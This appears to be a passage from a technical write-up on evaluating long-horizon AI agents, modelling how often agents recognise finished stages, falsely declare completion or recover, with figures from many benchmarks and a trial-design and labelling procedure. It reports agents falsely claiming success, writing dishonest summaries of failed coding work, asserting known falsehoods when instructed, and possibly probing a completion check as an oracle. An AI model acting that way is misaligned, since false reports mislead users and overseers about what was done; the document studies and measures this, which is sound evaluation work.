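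Many of the errors were in a different application from the one on screen when the agent took over. In those cases, agents went back to the application where the error began in only 33% of runs and completed the task in about one in ten of those, for an overall success rate of about 3%. When Hu and colleagues told the agents where the error was, they went back in 93% of runs, but still succeeded in only about one in ten of those. Mistaken completions may be especially hard to repair, since agents recovered 2 of 86 runs with termination errors (which include premature completion and endless loops), even when told where the error was.

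These rates probably understate c for agents in general, because the sample includes only failed runs and so leaves out mistakes that agents caught and repaired the first time. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (Rahman, Kim and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by examining both successful and failed runs, 2,518 in total, in software engineering, terminal use and science. After a first mistake, agents went on to solve the task in 30.5% of runs, and in 38.5% they never detected the mistake. But these figures cover all kinds of mistakes, many of which are easier to detect than a wrong belief that a stage is finished. Recovery also depended on the setting. Software-engineering agents often missed their own mistakes but recovered because the environment gave detailed feedback, while agents working in a terminal noticed more of their mistakes but stayed stuck.

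Later stages can supply such feedback. In the social-media tasks of *SkillHorizon*, agents sometimes ran a script successfully and passed on its output, but a later business check rejected it. The rejection rate for these submissions was 3.4% on the smallest tasks and 16.5% on the largest. An agent can see from a rejection that something upstream is wrong, so it is more likely to go back. It gets no such signal from a backup script that copies files without contacting the web server.

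The formula also assumes that work on the stage resumes from an equivalent state. *Lost in Recovery* (Bang, Park and colleagues, 2026) proposes a strict test, in which the same later actions must lead to the same outcome from the recovered state as from the original. Comparing screenshots is not enough, because a configuration file may have changed without any visible sign. Agents seldom restored an earlier state unprompted, but their success rate rose more than tenfold when the researchers gave them the target state and a policy for restoring it. A poor recovery could also derail a run. An agent that returns to its web server after an hour of other changes may face a harder job than it did at first. If its chance of recognised success on every later pass were half the original, with M unchanged, being certain to return would raise the one-stage figure only from 0.545 to 0.622.

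### Four identical stages

Suppose a task requires success in all four of its stages, each with the step probabilities of the running example. The evaluator scores the last stage by the state of the world when the run ends. This is often the right rule for a dangerous capability, since the harm is the same whether or not the agent knows it has succeeded. The agent has to recognise its success in each of the first three stages to move on, but in the last stage it only has to leave the success condition met.

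The simple product uses the attainment rate from trials that a script halts at the first success, which is 0.667 per stage. This gives 0.667⁴, or 0.198. Without repair, the joined chain gives

**0.545³ × 0.636 = 0.103**

and with certain repair it gives 0.698³ × 0.636 = 0.216. The last factor is the same in both, because no later stage exists in which the agent could discover a mistake in the fourth. If the agent must also declare the last stage finished, the last factor becomes 0.545, and the results are 0.089 and 0.185.

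| Return probability c | Recognised success in one stage | Four stages, last scored by the world | Four stages, last also declared |
|---|---|---|---|
| **0** | 0.545 | 0.103 | 0.089 |
| **0.25** | 0.577 | 0.122 | 0.105 |
| **0.50** | 0.612 | 0.146 | 0.125 |
| **0.75** | 0.652 | 0.177 | 0.151 |
| **1** | 0.698 | 0.216 | 0.185 |

The estimate falls from 0.198 to 0.103 for two reasons. First, the halted trials include successes on servers that the agent would later have broken. Grading each stage at its end corrects this and lowers the product to 0.636⁴, or 0.164. Second, unrecognised successes in the first three stages account for the rest of the fall. Mistaken completions do not contribute to the fall, because the simple product already counts an unfinished stage as a failure.

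Mistaken completions matter once the agent can repair them. A stage trial that ends in one counts as a failure, but in a complete run the agent may return to the stage and continue. At c = 1, this gain outweighs the loss from unrecognised successes, and the joined estimate of 0.216 exceeds the simple product. Whether the simple product can serve as an upper bound therefore depends partly on c. Using the 30.5% recovery rate from Rahman and colleagues as a rough value for c would give a four-stage estimate of 0.127.

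The value of c can differ between stages, because a mistake made earlier has more later stages in which the agent might discover it. Suppose that each later stage gives the agent a 50% chance of discovering any earlier mistake and going back. Then c is 0.875, 0.75 and 0.5 for the first three stages, and the result is 0.171. The decline with delay that Hu and colleagues measured would reduce the advantage of the earlier stages, since a mistake found two stages later is also older.

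For agents that retry whole attempts, Liu and colleagues prove a similar product for the case without repair. If each attempt is rejected with probability at most ρ, the agent stops after R rejections, and at most a share α of accepted results is wrong, then the chance of getting all N steps right is at least

**[(1 − ρᴿ)(1 − α)]ᴺ**

The bound is exact when these rates hold at every step and no wrong acceptance can be undone. In the earlier retry example, where a third of accepted results are wrong, the probability that all four stages succeed is 0.061 with five attempts per stage and 0.151 with ten. More attempts cannot raise it above (2/3)⁴, or about 0.2. Liu and colleagues note that a system able to repair errors can also succeed after a wrong acceptance. Their product does not count those successes.

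### Clean, contaminated and failed runs

A smaller model omits the stages and tracks only the condition of the run. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) uses three states. A *clean* run contains no uncorrected error, a *contaminated* run contains one but can still recover, and a *failed* run can no longer recover. In the matrix below, e and b are defined as in the combined matrix, and q is the chance that a step introduces an error.

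| From | Clean | Contaminated | Failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Clean** | 1 − q | q | 0 |
| **Contaminated** | e | 1 − e − b | b |
| **Failed** | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Wang and colleagues set q to 0.03 and b to 0.05 and follow the run for 100 steps. Raising the recovery rate from 0 to 0.25 per step increases the chance that the run has not failed from about 0.1 to about 0.6, and the chance that it is clean from about 0.05 to about 0.6. The table gives these two cases to two decimal places, along with two intermediate cases calculated from the same matrix.

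| Recovery rate e | Return probability e/(e + b) | Not failed after 100 steps | Clean after 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| **0** | 0 | 0.11 | 0.05 |
| **0.05** | 0.50 | 0.31 | 0.23 |
| **0.10** | 0.67 | 0.44 | 0.36 |
| **0.25** | 0.83 | 0.64 | 0.58 |

The first row for clean runs uses the familiar calculation of raising the per-step success rate to the number of steps, here 0.97¹⁰⁰. Recovery has a much larger effect than in the four-stage example because a run of 100 steps has many more chances to go wrong. Without recovery, a run has an even chance of containing an uncorrected error by about step 23. With a recovery rate of 0.25, it has a better than even chance of being clean at step 100.

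The model has no success state, so every run fails if it goes on long enough. An evaluator can use it to estimate how long a run stays usable, but still needs the stages to estimate the chance of finishing a task.

The parameters are illustrative, and recovery appears to be rare in Wang and colleagues' own data. They had a language model annotate 95 failed runs by multi-agent systems. In 72% of the runs, something in the record contradicted the error before the run failed, and in 88% of those no agent acted on it. Agents responded to a problem in 34 runs, usually by changing the plan or trying again, but never fully removed the error. The sample contains only failed runs, so it can't be used to estimate e, but it does show how a return can go wrong. Agents typically changed their next action but kept the false belief behind it, so the problem recurred. In 56 runs, restoring an earlier state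 would not have helped, because the fault lay in the plan, the task brief or a stopping rule and the agent would have repeated it.

### What the joined model assumes

The joined model sets no limit on the total number of steps across stages. The probabilities g and h allow a run to end within a stage, but they do not rise when earlier stages have used many steps. In the running example, a stage that ends in recognised success takes 10 steps on average, so four such stages average 40. If the harness also stopped the whole run after 40 steps, only about 57% of the runs that would otherwise reach recognised success in all four stages would finish in time, and the result without repair would drop from 0.089 to about 0.051. For a limit of L steps, *Measuring the Unmeasurable* replaces NR with (I − Qᴸ)NR. Returns also use steps, so a limit removes some of the benefit of repair.

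A larger budget can help less than the model implies. When *SkillHorizon* extended the tool allowance for runs that had already hit a failure, the average share of goals completed rose from 61.0% to 88.6% on the smallest tasks, but only from 51.2% to 56.9% on the largest. Agents on the large tasks also repaired a smaller share of failed goals within seven further checks, 73.0% compared with 87.9% on the smallest tasks. Stage probabilities measured in short trials may therefore be too high for the same stages late in a long run.

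The model also assumes that an agent's prospects depend only on its current state, so an agent in W₂ has the same prospects whether it passed the first stage at once or after three returns. Rahman and colleagues found that a step was roughly 11 to 14 times as likely to be wrong if the previous step was wrong. Separate contaminated states account for some of this dependence because they can have their own error rates, but an agent that has returned to W₁ may still have the faulty notes that misled it before. An evaluator can give repeat visits their own states, though this adds parameters to estimate, and can test on complete runs whether the simpler chain is adequate.

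Finally, the model assumes that no shared cause links the stages. In the earlier example, where the agent loads the page in only half the runs, recognised success averages 0.30 per stage, so the product for four stages is 0.30⁴, or 0.008. But if the agent's habit lasts for the whole run, half the runs succeed with probability 0.60⁴ and the other half never succeed, so the true probability is 0.065, eight times as high. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* proves the same inequality for repeated trials of one task. When the trials share a hidden condition, the chance that all of them succeed is at least the product of their average success rates.

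## How often agents miss or wrongly declare completion

The values in the running example, such as d = 0.82 and f = 0.6, are illustrative. Published measurements suggest what real values look like, but most describe whole tasks, and few allow an estimate of both d and f. Estimating f requires failed runs and a record of whether the agent claimed success. Estimating d requires successful runs and a record of whether the agent noticed the success, but many benchmarks supply only failed runs.

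### Scoring the world and the report separately

VIGIL, Chen and colleagues' simulated-house benchmark, supplies both. Its 1,000 episodes are split evenly among eight task types, which range from clicking on a named object to clearing an obstacle before using an appliance. The agent sees one camera image per step and gets no message about whether an action worked. It must end the episode with a report such as "success", "fail" or "open", which a program compares with the hidden state of the house. The agent passes only if it reached the goal and reported correctly.

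Two of the 20 models reached the goal almost equally often, Doubao-Seed-1.8 in 40.4% of episodes and InternVL3.5-38B in 39.9%. But Doubao passed 37.1% of episodes and InternVL only 17.4%. Dividing passes by goals reached gives d, and dividing false claims of success by goals missed gives f. The table lists d and f for seven of the models.

| Model | Goal reached | Reached and correctly reported | d | Goal missed | Missed but "success" reported | f |
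|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Gemini 3.1 Pro** | 577 | 564 | 0.98 | 423 | 225 | 0.53 |
| **Doubao-Seed-1.8** | 404 | 371 | 0.92 | 596 | 353 | 0.59 |
| **GPT-5.4** | 292 | 247 | 0.85 | 708 | 302 | 0.43 |
| **Claude Sonnet 4** | 252 | 211 | 0.84 | 748 | 650 | 0.87 |
| **Qwen3.6-27B** | 467 | 378 | 0.81 | 533 | 165 | 0.31 |
| **Qwen3-VL-32B** | 392 | 189 | 0.48 | 608 | 153 | 0.25 |
| **InternVL3.5-38B** | 399 | 174 | 0.44 | 601 | 49 | 0.08 |

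A high d doesn't by itself show good judgement. An agent that ended every episode by reporting success would have a d of 1 on ordinary goals, but also an f of 1. Claude Sonnet 4 comes closest to this. InternVL made few false claims because it made few claims of any kind, and it ended 66.1% of all episodes without a report. Qwen3-VL-32B reports success more readily in its "thinking" mode, which lets it reason before acting. It reaches fewer goals in this mode, but d rises from 0.48 to 0.86 and f from 0.25 to 0.38.

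The false-report rates that Chen and colleagues publish, such as 69.9% for Claude Sonnet 4 and 54.0% for GPT-5.4, are shares of all episodes and include wrong reports other than claims of success, so they are not values of f. It would also be a mistake to count every report as a declaration of success. GPT-5.4 submitted a report in 86% of the episodes in which it missed the goal, but only about half of those reports claimed success.

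Some passes were lost for reasons largely unrelated to noticing an achievement. In one task type, the agent only has to look at an object and report its state, such as whether a microwave is open. Without those episodes, d is 0.95 for Doubao and 0.36 for InternVL, a larger difference than in the table.

d also depends on what the agent has to notice, so a single d for each agent would hide differences between tasks. InternVL correctly reported 46 of its 63 successes at finding a hidden object, which ends with the object in view, but only 20 of its 99 successes at clicking on a named object, which changes nothing in the house. The clicking episodes also allowed only five steps, so the agent had less time to report. Qwen3.6-27B reported 69 of the 71 times it got close enough to an object, but only 36 of the 68 times it also had to operate the object.

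When agents correctly reported success, they did so an average of 0.9 to 1.9 steps after reaching the goal. InternVL averaged 1.4 steps, but it made no report in half of the episodes in which it reached the goal. If its chance of recognizing success were the same at every step of every episode, the 1.4-step delay would imply an r of about 0.7, and with four steps left it would miss fewer than 1% of its successes. The misses therefore cluster in particular episodes or task types, and an averaged r makes the step-by-step chain too optimistic when this happens.

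### What feedback changes

Wasting steps on blocked paths and out-of-reach objects might be the only reason agents fail to notice that they have succeeded. Chen and colleagues tested this by adding two signals after each action, one for a blocked path and one for an object too far away. Neither signal shows whether the agent has reached the goal.

Gemini 3.1 Pro's goal-reaching rate rose by 13.9 percentage points and its pass rate by 13.0, so it detected nearly all of its additional successes. For Qwen3.6-27B, these rates rose by 8.0 and 12.1 points, which raises its d from 0.81 to about 0.91. InternVL ran into obstacles much less often, 7.4 times per episode instead of 11.9, but its d rose only from 0.44 to about 0.48. Wasted steps therefore explain some missed successes for some models, but few of InternVL's.

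With the signals, Claude Sonnet 4's rate of false reports fell by 23.0 points, and its average steps per episode rose from 6.8 to 10.8. Its pass rate rose by only 0.9 points, and the share of episodes without any report rose by 8.5 points. In many cases where it would have claimed completion early, it kept working and still failed. In the one-stage chain, mistaken completions became plain failures, a change that the attainment rate alone would not reveal.

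An evaluator should therefore not use estimates of d or f from an environment with little feedback in one with a lot. A terminal that prints error messages gives an agent more feedback than VIGIL's camera does.

### False claims among failed runs

Most other studies start with failed runs and count how many the agent presented as successes. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* examines 9,876 runs by eight model families on tau2-bench, a benchmark of simulated customer service. Of these, 1,730 failed the benchmark's check of the final database state. A text search of the agent's closing message labels 616 of the failures as false successes, in which the agent claimed completion, 753 as honest failures, in which it admitted failing, and 361 as ambiguous. A person who checked 200 of the unambiguous labels agreed with 91.5% of them.

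These counts give an f of 0.36, or at most 0.56 if every ambiguous message was a false claim. The probability that a run ends in a mistaken completion is much lower, about 6%, because the agents succeeded in 82% of runs. Using 0.06 as f, or 0.36 as the probability of mistaken completion per run, would be wrong by a factor of six.

The share also varied widely around the average. False successes made up 13% of failures by GPT-5.2 and 79% of failures by Qwen3-Max-Thinking, a model trained to reason at length. The results by domain were as follows:

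| Domain | Failed runs | False success | Honest failure | Ambiguous |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Airline** | 393 | 45% | 38% | 17% |
| **Retail** | 895 | 47% | 28% | 24% |
| **Telecom** | 442 | 3% | 79% | 18% |

In the airline and retail tasks, only the agent can change the records, so a customer told that a refund has gone through has no way to check. In the telecom tasks, the simulated customer holds the faulty phone and can see whether it works. The customer can therefore contradict a premature claim of success immediately, which gives the agent a reason to continue or admit failure. This explanation is plausible, but the comparison doesn't isolate it. Telecom is the only domain of its kind in the benchmark, it contributed only 15 false successes, and its tasks differ in other ways.

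The study also covers AppWorld, where agents write code to operate personal apps such as email and music players. When an agent finishes, it can write "success" or "fail" to a database, so no one has to interpret its prose. Agents wrote "success" in 1,425 (75.8%) of the 1,879 failed runs that had such an entry.

That percentage excludes two agent designs that always write "success" when they finish, as well as runs that stopped without writing anything. For the two remaining designs, 1,042 runs had no entry. If all of them failed, counting them lowers f to 1,425/2,921, or 0.49. The lower figure is closer to f as the stage model defines it, because an agent that stops without declaring anything has failed without claiming success.

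In AppWorld, agents falsely claimed success in 88.2% of failures at the lowest difficulty level and 70.1% at the highest, so an evaluator cannot assume that f is small for an easy stage. On the easy tasks, agents that falsely claimed success had made an average of 23 calls to the apps, compared with 37 for agents that admitted failure.

### Incomplete outputs and target counts

Newer models often wrongly declare completion too. *DevicesWorld* (Li, Geng and colleagues, 2026) tested five agents on tasks that spread information and results across phones, Linux computers and simulated smart homes. Success rates ranged from 9.5% to 12.5%. Of the failed runs, 41.7% used up their budget and 58.3% ended with a wrong declaration of completion, so f is 0.58. By model, f was 0.75 for GPT-5.5, 0.61 for Claude Opus 4.8 and 0.38 for Qwen3.7-Plus, which ran out of steps more often. GPT-5.5 failed 88% of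 its tasks, so it wrongly declared completion in about two thirds of all its runs.

In 45.1% of the wrong declarations, the main fault was an output with the wrong content, such as a spreadsheet without a required column. In another 25.7%, the agent had worked on all the devices but left requirements unmet on at least two. GPT-5.5 was the most likely to treat a click on "save" or "send" as proof that the file or message existed, which was the main fault in 19.7% of its wrong declarations. The silent start command in the web-server example could lead an agent to make the same mistake.

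Goals with a target count give very different results. In *Push Your Agent*, Cai, Zhu and colleagues (2026) asked agents to complete a given number of small data and file tasks, each checked automatically. In half of the 24 configurations, the controlling software prevented runs from ending early. In the other half, 247 of 288 runs failed, but only eight of those failures ended with a false claim of completion, so f was about 0.03. Another 102 stopped early without claiming to be finished, and the rest ran out of budget. All eight false claims came from one agent design with two older models, GPT-4.1 mini and GPT-4.1.

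This is probably because a count is easy to compare with a target, and the checker accepts or rejects each item along the way. Agents can still stop early even when they can count their progress. On a related task, finding items in code repositories, the coding agents Claude Code and Codex CLI each succeeded in seven of nine cases when the target was 50 items, but in three of nine when it was 100. A checklist in the instructions didn't raise either figure. Treating every early stop as a false completion would greatly exaggerate f for such agents.

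### Evidence that agents and judges overlook

Agents sometimes make false claims even when they have evidence to the contrary. In most of the 95 failed runs that Wang and colleagues annotated, evidence contradicted the error but no agent acted on it. In 41 runs, the evidence was in an agent's input and no agent mentioned it. In 19, an agent acknowledged the evidence but carried on. In one case, an agent checking the distances to some gyms noted that the figures were "simulated" but still reported the gyms as verified. A language model assigned these labels, and Wang and colleagues did not measure its agreement with human annotators.

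In the same sample, agents appeared to give a wrong output in 72 runs and no answer in the other 23, which would make f 0.76. But Wang and colleagues found 25 runs in the source data in which the model provider's content filter had stopped the lead agent and the harness had then printed its own answer. About 16 of these were in the annotated sample. If all 16 were counted among the 72 wrong outputs, agents produced only 56 of those outputs, and f would be 0.59.

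Language models that grade other agents' runs have similar trouble. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* reports how well five such judges told false successes from real ones on tau2-bench. The score is the chance that a judge rates a random false success as more suspect than a random real one, so guessing scores 0.5. The best combination of judge and prompt scored 0.64. Giving that judge the full task specification did not help, as it then scored 0.63.

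The judges appear to rely on how confident the agent sounds. They consistently rated honest failures as more likely to have failed than false successes, scoring 0.18 to 0.30 on the same scale. Neither group had completed the task, so a judge that considered only outcomes would have scored about 0.5.

The same reasoning undermines the study's claim that judges also fail on AppWorld, where the best score was 0.54. That comparison contained only false successes and honest failures, so a judge that correctly recognised every run as incomplete would have scored about 0.5. The result therefore does not show that the judges missed anything.

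A simple classifier trained on word patterns did better on tau2-bench, scoring 0.83 on tasks it had not seen. When it flagged the most suspicious 10% of runs, it caught 72% of the false successes, compared with 13% for the best judge, although half of its flags were false alarms. It also depended on the vocabulary of its domain, scoring below 0.7 when trained on airline runs and tested on retail runs, or the reverse. For a stage with a checkable condition, a script that checks the state of the environment avoids these errors. If an evaluator has to use a judge, the estimates of d and f need a correction for the judge's errors.

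### Statements and beliefs

All of these studies measure what agents report, which can differ from what they believe. The clearest example is the two AppWorld designs that always write "success" on finishing. That entry is part of their routine for ending a run and carries no information about whether the task succeeded. In VIGIL, 65% to 88% of each model's false claims of success came when it had made no measurable progress towards the goal. Chen and colleagues point out that a model may have misjudged the situation or used the report as a way to exit.

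Reports can also make d look too low. One model in VIGIL, RoboBrain2.5-4B, met the condition in 94.4% of the episodes that asked for an object's state but passed none of them, because it never used labels such as "open" or "off". The model may well have recognised the states, but its score of zero reflects the wrong choice of label and does not measure that ability.

A model can also claim something it does not believe. Anthropic describes its model Mythos 5.1 as more willing than recent Claude models to assert things it knows to be false when a system prompt instructs it to. An evaluator's instructions could lead to such claims, for example by telling the agent to confirm completion before moving on.

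Digital Applied (2026), a consultancy summarising an Anthropic system card, reports a test in which models had to summarise a coding session with failed tests and missing features. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote a dishonest summary in 65.2% of cases, Claude Fable 5 in 4.6% and Claude Opus 4.8 in 3.7%. Yet Opus 4.8 wrongly declared completion in 61% of its failed runs in *DevicesWorld*. The tasks are too different for a direct comparison, but the most likely explanation is that the failures were visible in the coding record, while in *DevicesWorld* the agent had to look for them. A low rate of dishonest summaries therefore does not imply a low f.

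In the stage model, an agent's next action matters more than its wording. If an agent tells the user its server is running and then goes back to fix it, its statement was false, but the model would count it as still working on that stage.

### From whole tasks to stages

Nearly all the figures above come from one declaration at the end of a whole task, and they don't transfer directly to single stages. In the four-stage example, each stage has a 0.545 chance of recognised success and a 0.218 chance of mistaken completion. If the agent never returns to a stage and its mistakes do not affect later stages, it declares all four stages finished in (0.545 + 0.218)⁴, or 34%, of runs. That declaration is correct in 8.9% of all runs and false in 25%. The task is unattained in 90% of runs, so f for the whole task is 0.28, although f for each stage is 0.6. The whole-task figure is lower because many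 runs stall before the final declaration.

The value of d behaves differently because a whole-task benchmark records a missed success as unrecognised only when the miss occurs in the last stage. If the agent misses its success in an earlier stage and stalls, it never attains the whole task, and the benchmark records an ordinary failure. In this example the benchmark would give a d of 0.857, which is the correct value for one stage under the same grading rule. An evaluator who applied that factor only once to the product of four attainment rates would leave out the three earlier chances to miss a success.

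An agent can also wrongly declare a whole task complete because it forgot part of it. In *DevicesWorld*, this was the main fault in 20.4% of the wrong declarations by UFO³, an agent that divides tasks into subtasks for each device. An agent has little opportunity to make this mistake in a stage trial whose instructions name the goal.

*Atomic-to-Compositional Generalization for Mobile Agents with A New Benchmark and Scheduling System* (Guo, Miao and colleagues, 2025) provides the closest evidence about separate stages. Phone-operating agents received tasks made of several subtasks, first as a single instruction and then one subtask at a time. The success rate of UI-TARS-7B rose from 11% to 60%, and that of M3A, an agent built on GPT-4o, rose from 57% to 80%. Splitting the task spares the agent from deciding when to move on, but this can explain only part of the gain because the researchers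 also helped the agent carry information from one subtask to the next.

One of the agents, OS-Atlas-7B, often failed to stop or switch after completing a subtask, which is the stage-level miss that d is meant to capture. Guo and colleagues don't give a rate for these misses, but the agent exhausted its budget in 72% of the benchmark's 50 tasks on local apps. M3A more often stopped too soon. It ended 34% of those tasks before meeting the requirements, and these early stops made up 68% of its failures.

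Those agents date from 2024 and early 2025, and the AppWorld runs also used older models, such as GPT-4o and Llama 3. Newer models may be better at recognising completion, but f won't necessarily fall as models improve, because it describes only the remaining failures. A stronger model may fail mainly where the mistake is hard to see, so f could rise even as mistaken completions become rarer.

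## Running stage trials and labelling transcripts

Published rates mostly describe whole tasks, so an evaluator who needs d and f for one stage has to run trials of that stage. The rule that ends each trial determines which probability the trials measure.

### Four stopping rules

The table shows four trial designs applied to the web-server stage, with the step probabilities from the running example. As before, D is (a + m + g)(r + u + h) − au, which equals 0.055. D′ is the same expression without m.

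| Design | The trial ends when | Success means | Formula | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Halt at attainment** | the server first answers, the agent declares, or the run ends | the server answered | a/(a + m + g) | 0.667 |
| **Correct declaration** | the agent declares or the run ends | the agent declared and the server answers | ar/D | 0.545 |
| **Final state** | the agent declares or the run ends | the server answers at the end | (ar + ah)/D | 0.636 |
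| **Refusal** | the agent declares correctly or the run ends | the agent declared correctly | ar/D′ | 0.698 |
| | | the server answered at some point | a/(a + g) | 0.833 |

The same agent scores from 0.545 to 0.833 on the same stage, and this spread matters greatly when the rate is used in an upper bound. The correct-declaration and final-state designs can share one set of runs. Dividing the correct-declaration rate by the final-state rate gives d under end-of-stage grading, which is 0.857. Trials that halt at attainment can't be used to calculate d.

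In the refusal design, the harness checks each declaration and sends the agent back to work if it is wrong. The transition with probability m then leads from the working state back to itself, so it no longer counts as an exit. D′ is 0.12 × 0.40 − 0.10 × 0.05 = 0.043, and recognised success is 0.10 × 0.30/0.043 = 0.698. This equals the one-stage result with certain repair, because a refusal is in effect an immediate and certain return. The agent can now leave the working state only by attaining the stage or by running out, so the chance that it ever attains the stage is 0.10/0.12 = 0.833.

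*Math Foundation Formalization Agent* (2026) describes a working system of this kind that writes computer-checked mathematics. When the model stops calling tools, the harness treats that as a declaration of completion and runs a check. If the check fails, the model gets task-specific feedback and continues. Any edit to the source cancels the previous compiler result, so the model can't rely on a pass from before its latest change.

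Refusals give the agent information that it would not have in a complete run. An agent could declare completion after every command and learn from the harness's responses when the server works, which would make its recognition look nearly perfect. The evaluator should therefore count refusals. The expected number in the running example is 0.28 per run, and a much higher count is evidence that the agent is using the check as a test. Replying only "not complete" also reveals less to the agent than naming the fault.

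The check itself has to be right. *How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?* (2026) points out that a gate that blocks actions based on its own record of the task also blocks correct actions when that record is wrong. A check that is too lenient lets incorrect work through. The mathematics system tests compilation and some local conditions while it runs, but leaves it to a later audit to check whether the formal statement means what it should, so a declaration that passes the first check may still be a mistaken completion.

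Feedback on single actions does not replace refusal. In the robot tasks of *RUIBench* (2026), 87.5% of failed episodes ended in a completion claim. Telling agents which actions had failed lowered this share only to 81.2%. Automatic retries lowered it to 75.0% but did not raise task success.

### Starting from a finished stage

If an agent rarely attains a stage, ordinary trials give few chances to observe d. The evaluator can get a chance in every trial by starting the agent in a finished state without telling it. For the web server, the evaluator sets up a machine that is already serving the site and gives the agent the usual instruction to get the site running. VIGIL's state-verification episodes, in which the object is already in the state that the agent must report, are a simple version of this.

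Such a trial begins in the chain's attained state, so it measures the d of 0.818 that goes with the halted attainment rate. If the agent breaks the server, the trial has to continue, because the agent may rebuild it. An evaluator who stopped at the first breakage would get r/(r + u + h), or 0.75, instead.

Gloaguen, Mündler and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agents Don't Know When to Act*, ran trials like this on 200 software bugs. They first applied the correct fix, then gave the agent the original bug report and counted any change to working code as a failure. Agents made such changes in 35% to 65% of cases. Claude Sonnet 4.6 left the code alone in 65.0% of runs.

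That figure is close to d for this agent only by coincidence. A language model read the transcripts and judged that Sonnet had acknowledged the fix in 68.0% of all runs. But Sonnet had acknowledged it in 25.7% of the runs in which it edited the code, and had not acknowledged it in 9.2% of the runs in which it left the code alone. These two kinds of mismatch nearly cancelled. They no longer did when Sonnet was instructed to reproduce the bug first, as it then acknowledged the fix in 79.5% of runs but left the code alone in only 65.5%. An evaluator should therefore label recognition separately from inaction.

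The wording of the task also changed the result. GPT-5.4 mini left the code alone in 88.5% of runs when told that reporting an already fixed bug was acceptable, 60.5% when given only the plain bug report, and 36.5% when asked for an edit. Trials for d should use the wording that the agent will get in the complete run.

### Starting from a nearly finished stage

To measure f, the evaluator starts the agent in a state that looks finished but has a planted defect. For example, the web server could be running but listening on a port that the firewall blocks. Its status reads "active", and only a request from outside shows that visitors can't reach it.

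Gloaguen and colleagues also ran this kind of trial, on 150 bugs to which they had applied a weaker model's incorrect fix. Sonnet made no meaningful change in 70.7% of runs, compared with 65.0% when the bug really was fixed. The instruction that allowed for an already fixed bug raised the rate to 81.3% on the incorrectly fixed code and 80.5% on the correctly fixed code. An evaluator who ran only the trials on correctly fixed code would have concluded that the instruction clearly improved Sonnet's judgement. The two sets of bugs differ, so small differences between the rates are unreliable, but the pattern is a good reason to run both kinds of trial.

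Planted defects can be too easy to find. Suppose that in 100 trials the agent repairs the port and declares success 90 times, and declares success without repairing it the other ten times. Every trial without a repair ends in a false declaration, so f is 1, although the agent was wrong in only a tenth of all trials. The evaluator should report both numbers. For the step-by-step chain, the useful figure is m, the number of wrong declarations divided by the number of steps the agent spent in the working state.

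A defect that needs two repairs also reveals when an agent stops halfway. In one *ClawForge* (2026) task, the agent finds an outdated follow-up task in a release plan and must retire it, then create a replacement and a matching calendar event. Agents commonly retired the old task without creating the new one, or the reverse. No model fully completed more than 17% of tasks of this type.

Real mistakes may be harder to detect than invented ones. For *SWE-Residual*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) collected real ones by letting three inexpensive models attempt programming and system-administration tasks. They kept the runs in which the model submitted its work as complete but hidden tests failed, and dropped any that had changed nothing or had ended through an infrastructure fault. Two people independently checked that each attempt was coherent and that the tests matched the request. Li and colleagues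 then rebuilt the state each attempt had left behind and confirmed that it still failed, which gave them 198 states. Half of those from DeepSWE, the larger source, already passed at least 98.4% of the hidden tests.

### Announced and unannounced pairs

To measure more directly how often agents fail because they don't recognize that a stage is finished, an evaluator can run pairs of trials from copies of the same finished state. In one trial of each pair, the instructions include the sentence "The web server is running and visitors can reach it." In the other, they instead include a neutral sentence of similar length, such as one giving the machine's name. Everything else is the same, and the evaluator scores the *next* stage.

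If the next stage has an attainment rate of 0.667, the announced trials should succeed at that rate. The unannounced ones should succeed at 0.818 × 0.667 = 0.545, provided that agents which fail to notice their success never move on. If half of those that stall move on anyway, the rate is about 0.59. The ratio of the two success rates therefore measures how much progress the agent loses by not being told it has succeeded, and it doesn't depend on how a labeller interprets the agent's statements. McNemar's test, which uses only the pairs whose outcomes differ, suits this comparison. Gloaguen and colleagues use it to compare instructions on the same bugs.

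The same study provides the closest published comparison to an announcement. When Gloaguen and colleagues added a test for the already fixed bug to the code, Sonnet's rate of correct inaction rose from 65.0% to 72.7% and GPT-5.4 mini's from 60.5% to 70.0%. The agents still had to find the test, run it and conclude that the bug was fixed, so telling them directly might have helped more.

### Distortions from prepared states

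An agent started from a prepared state lacks the knowledge it would have gained by doing the earlier work, which can make recognition harder. A fresh budget makes recognition easier, but the evaluator can correct for this by giving the agent only the steps it would typically have left.

Clues in the environment can also affect whether an agent correctly takes no action. Gloaguen and colleagues normally left the project's history visible, with the fix as its latest change. When they removed the history and the ready-made test environment, Sonnet's rate of correct inaction fell from 65.0% to 50.0%.

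Inherited work can also change how an agent approaches a task. Gemini 3.8 Flash solved 72.2% of the DeepSWE tasks from a clean start but only 20.0% from the nearly finished states that Li and colleagues collected. Across five agents, 58.9% to 88.2% of the failed runs ended with exactly the same tests failing as at the start, although the agents passed most of those tests from a clean start. Li and colleagues use the term acceptance bias for this behavior, in which the agent treats the existing work as the definition of the task and stops checking it against the request. In one run, Gemini inspected the inherited changes, ran the visible tests, changed no files and reported that it had implemented the requested package.

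Starting an agent on nearly finished work therefore differs from letting it reach that point itself, and an f measured this way may be too high for work that the agent did itself. Agents may be just as likely to keep their own mistakes as inherited ones, so the size of the difference is unknown. *The Handoff Tax* (2026), which switches models in the middle of a task, suggests that inherited work products matter more than a change of author alone. In its tests with instructions spread over several messages, quality stayed mostly stable after a switch unless earlier turns had produced parts of the deliverable.

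The evaluator can measure the distortion by running both versions. *You're Right, Let Me Fix It* (2026), a study of how agents damage correct work after a false accusation, uses two kinds of task. In one, the correct result is already present when the episode begins, and the instructions attribute it to earlier work. In the other, the agent produces the result itself and is accused later in the same episode. An evaluator measuring f could similarly let the agent build the server and then block the port.

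### A labelling procedure

Targeted trials still need labels, as do ordinary ones. The following procedure turns a run into the events that the chain counts.

1. **Log the world at every step.** After each command, the harness runs the check for every stage, including those already finished, and stores the results where the agent can't see them. It should wait a few seconds after a start command, in case the service crashes. It should also leave no traces, since an agent that finds the evaluator's page requests in the server's access log has been told the answer. The log has to keep the whole series of results. *CodeActionBench* counts each checkpoint once, when the agent first reaches it, and ignores later losses. That is enough to measure progress but hides undoing.

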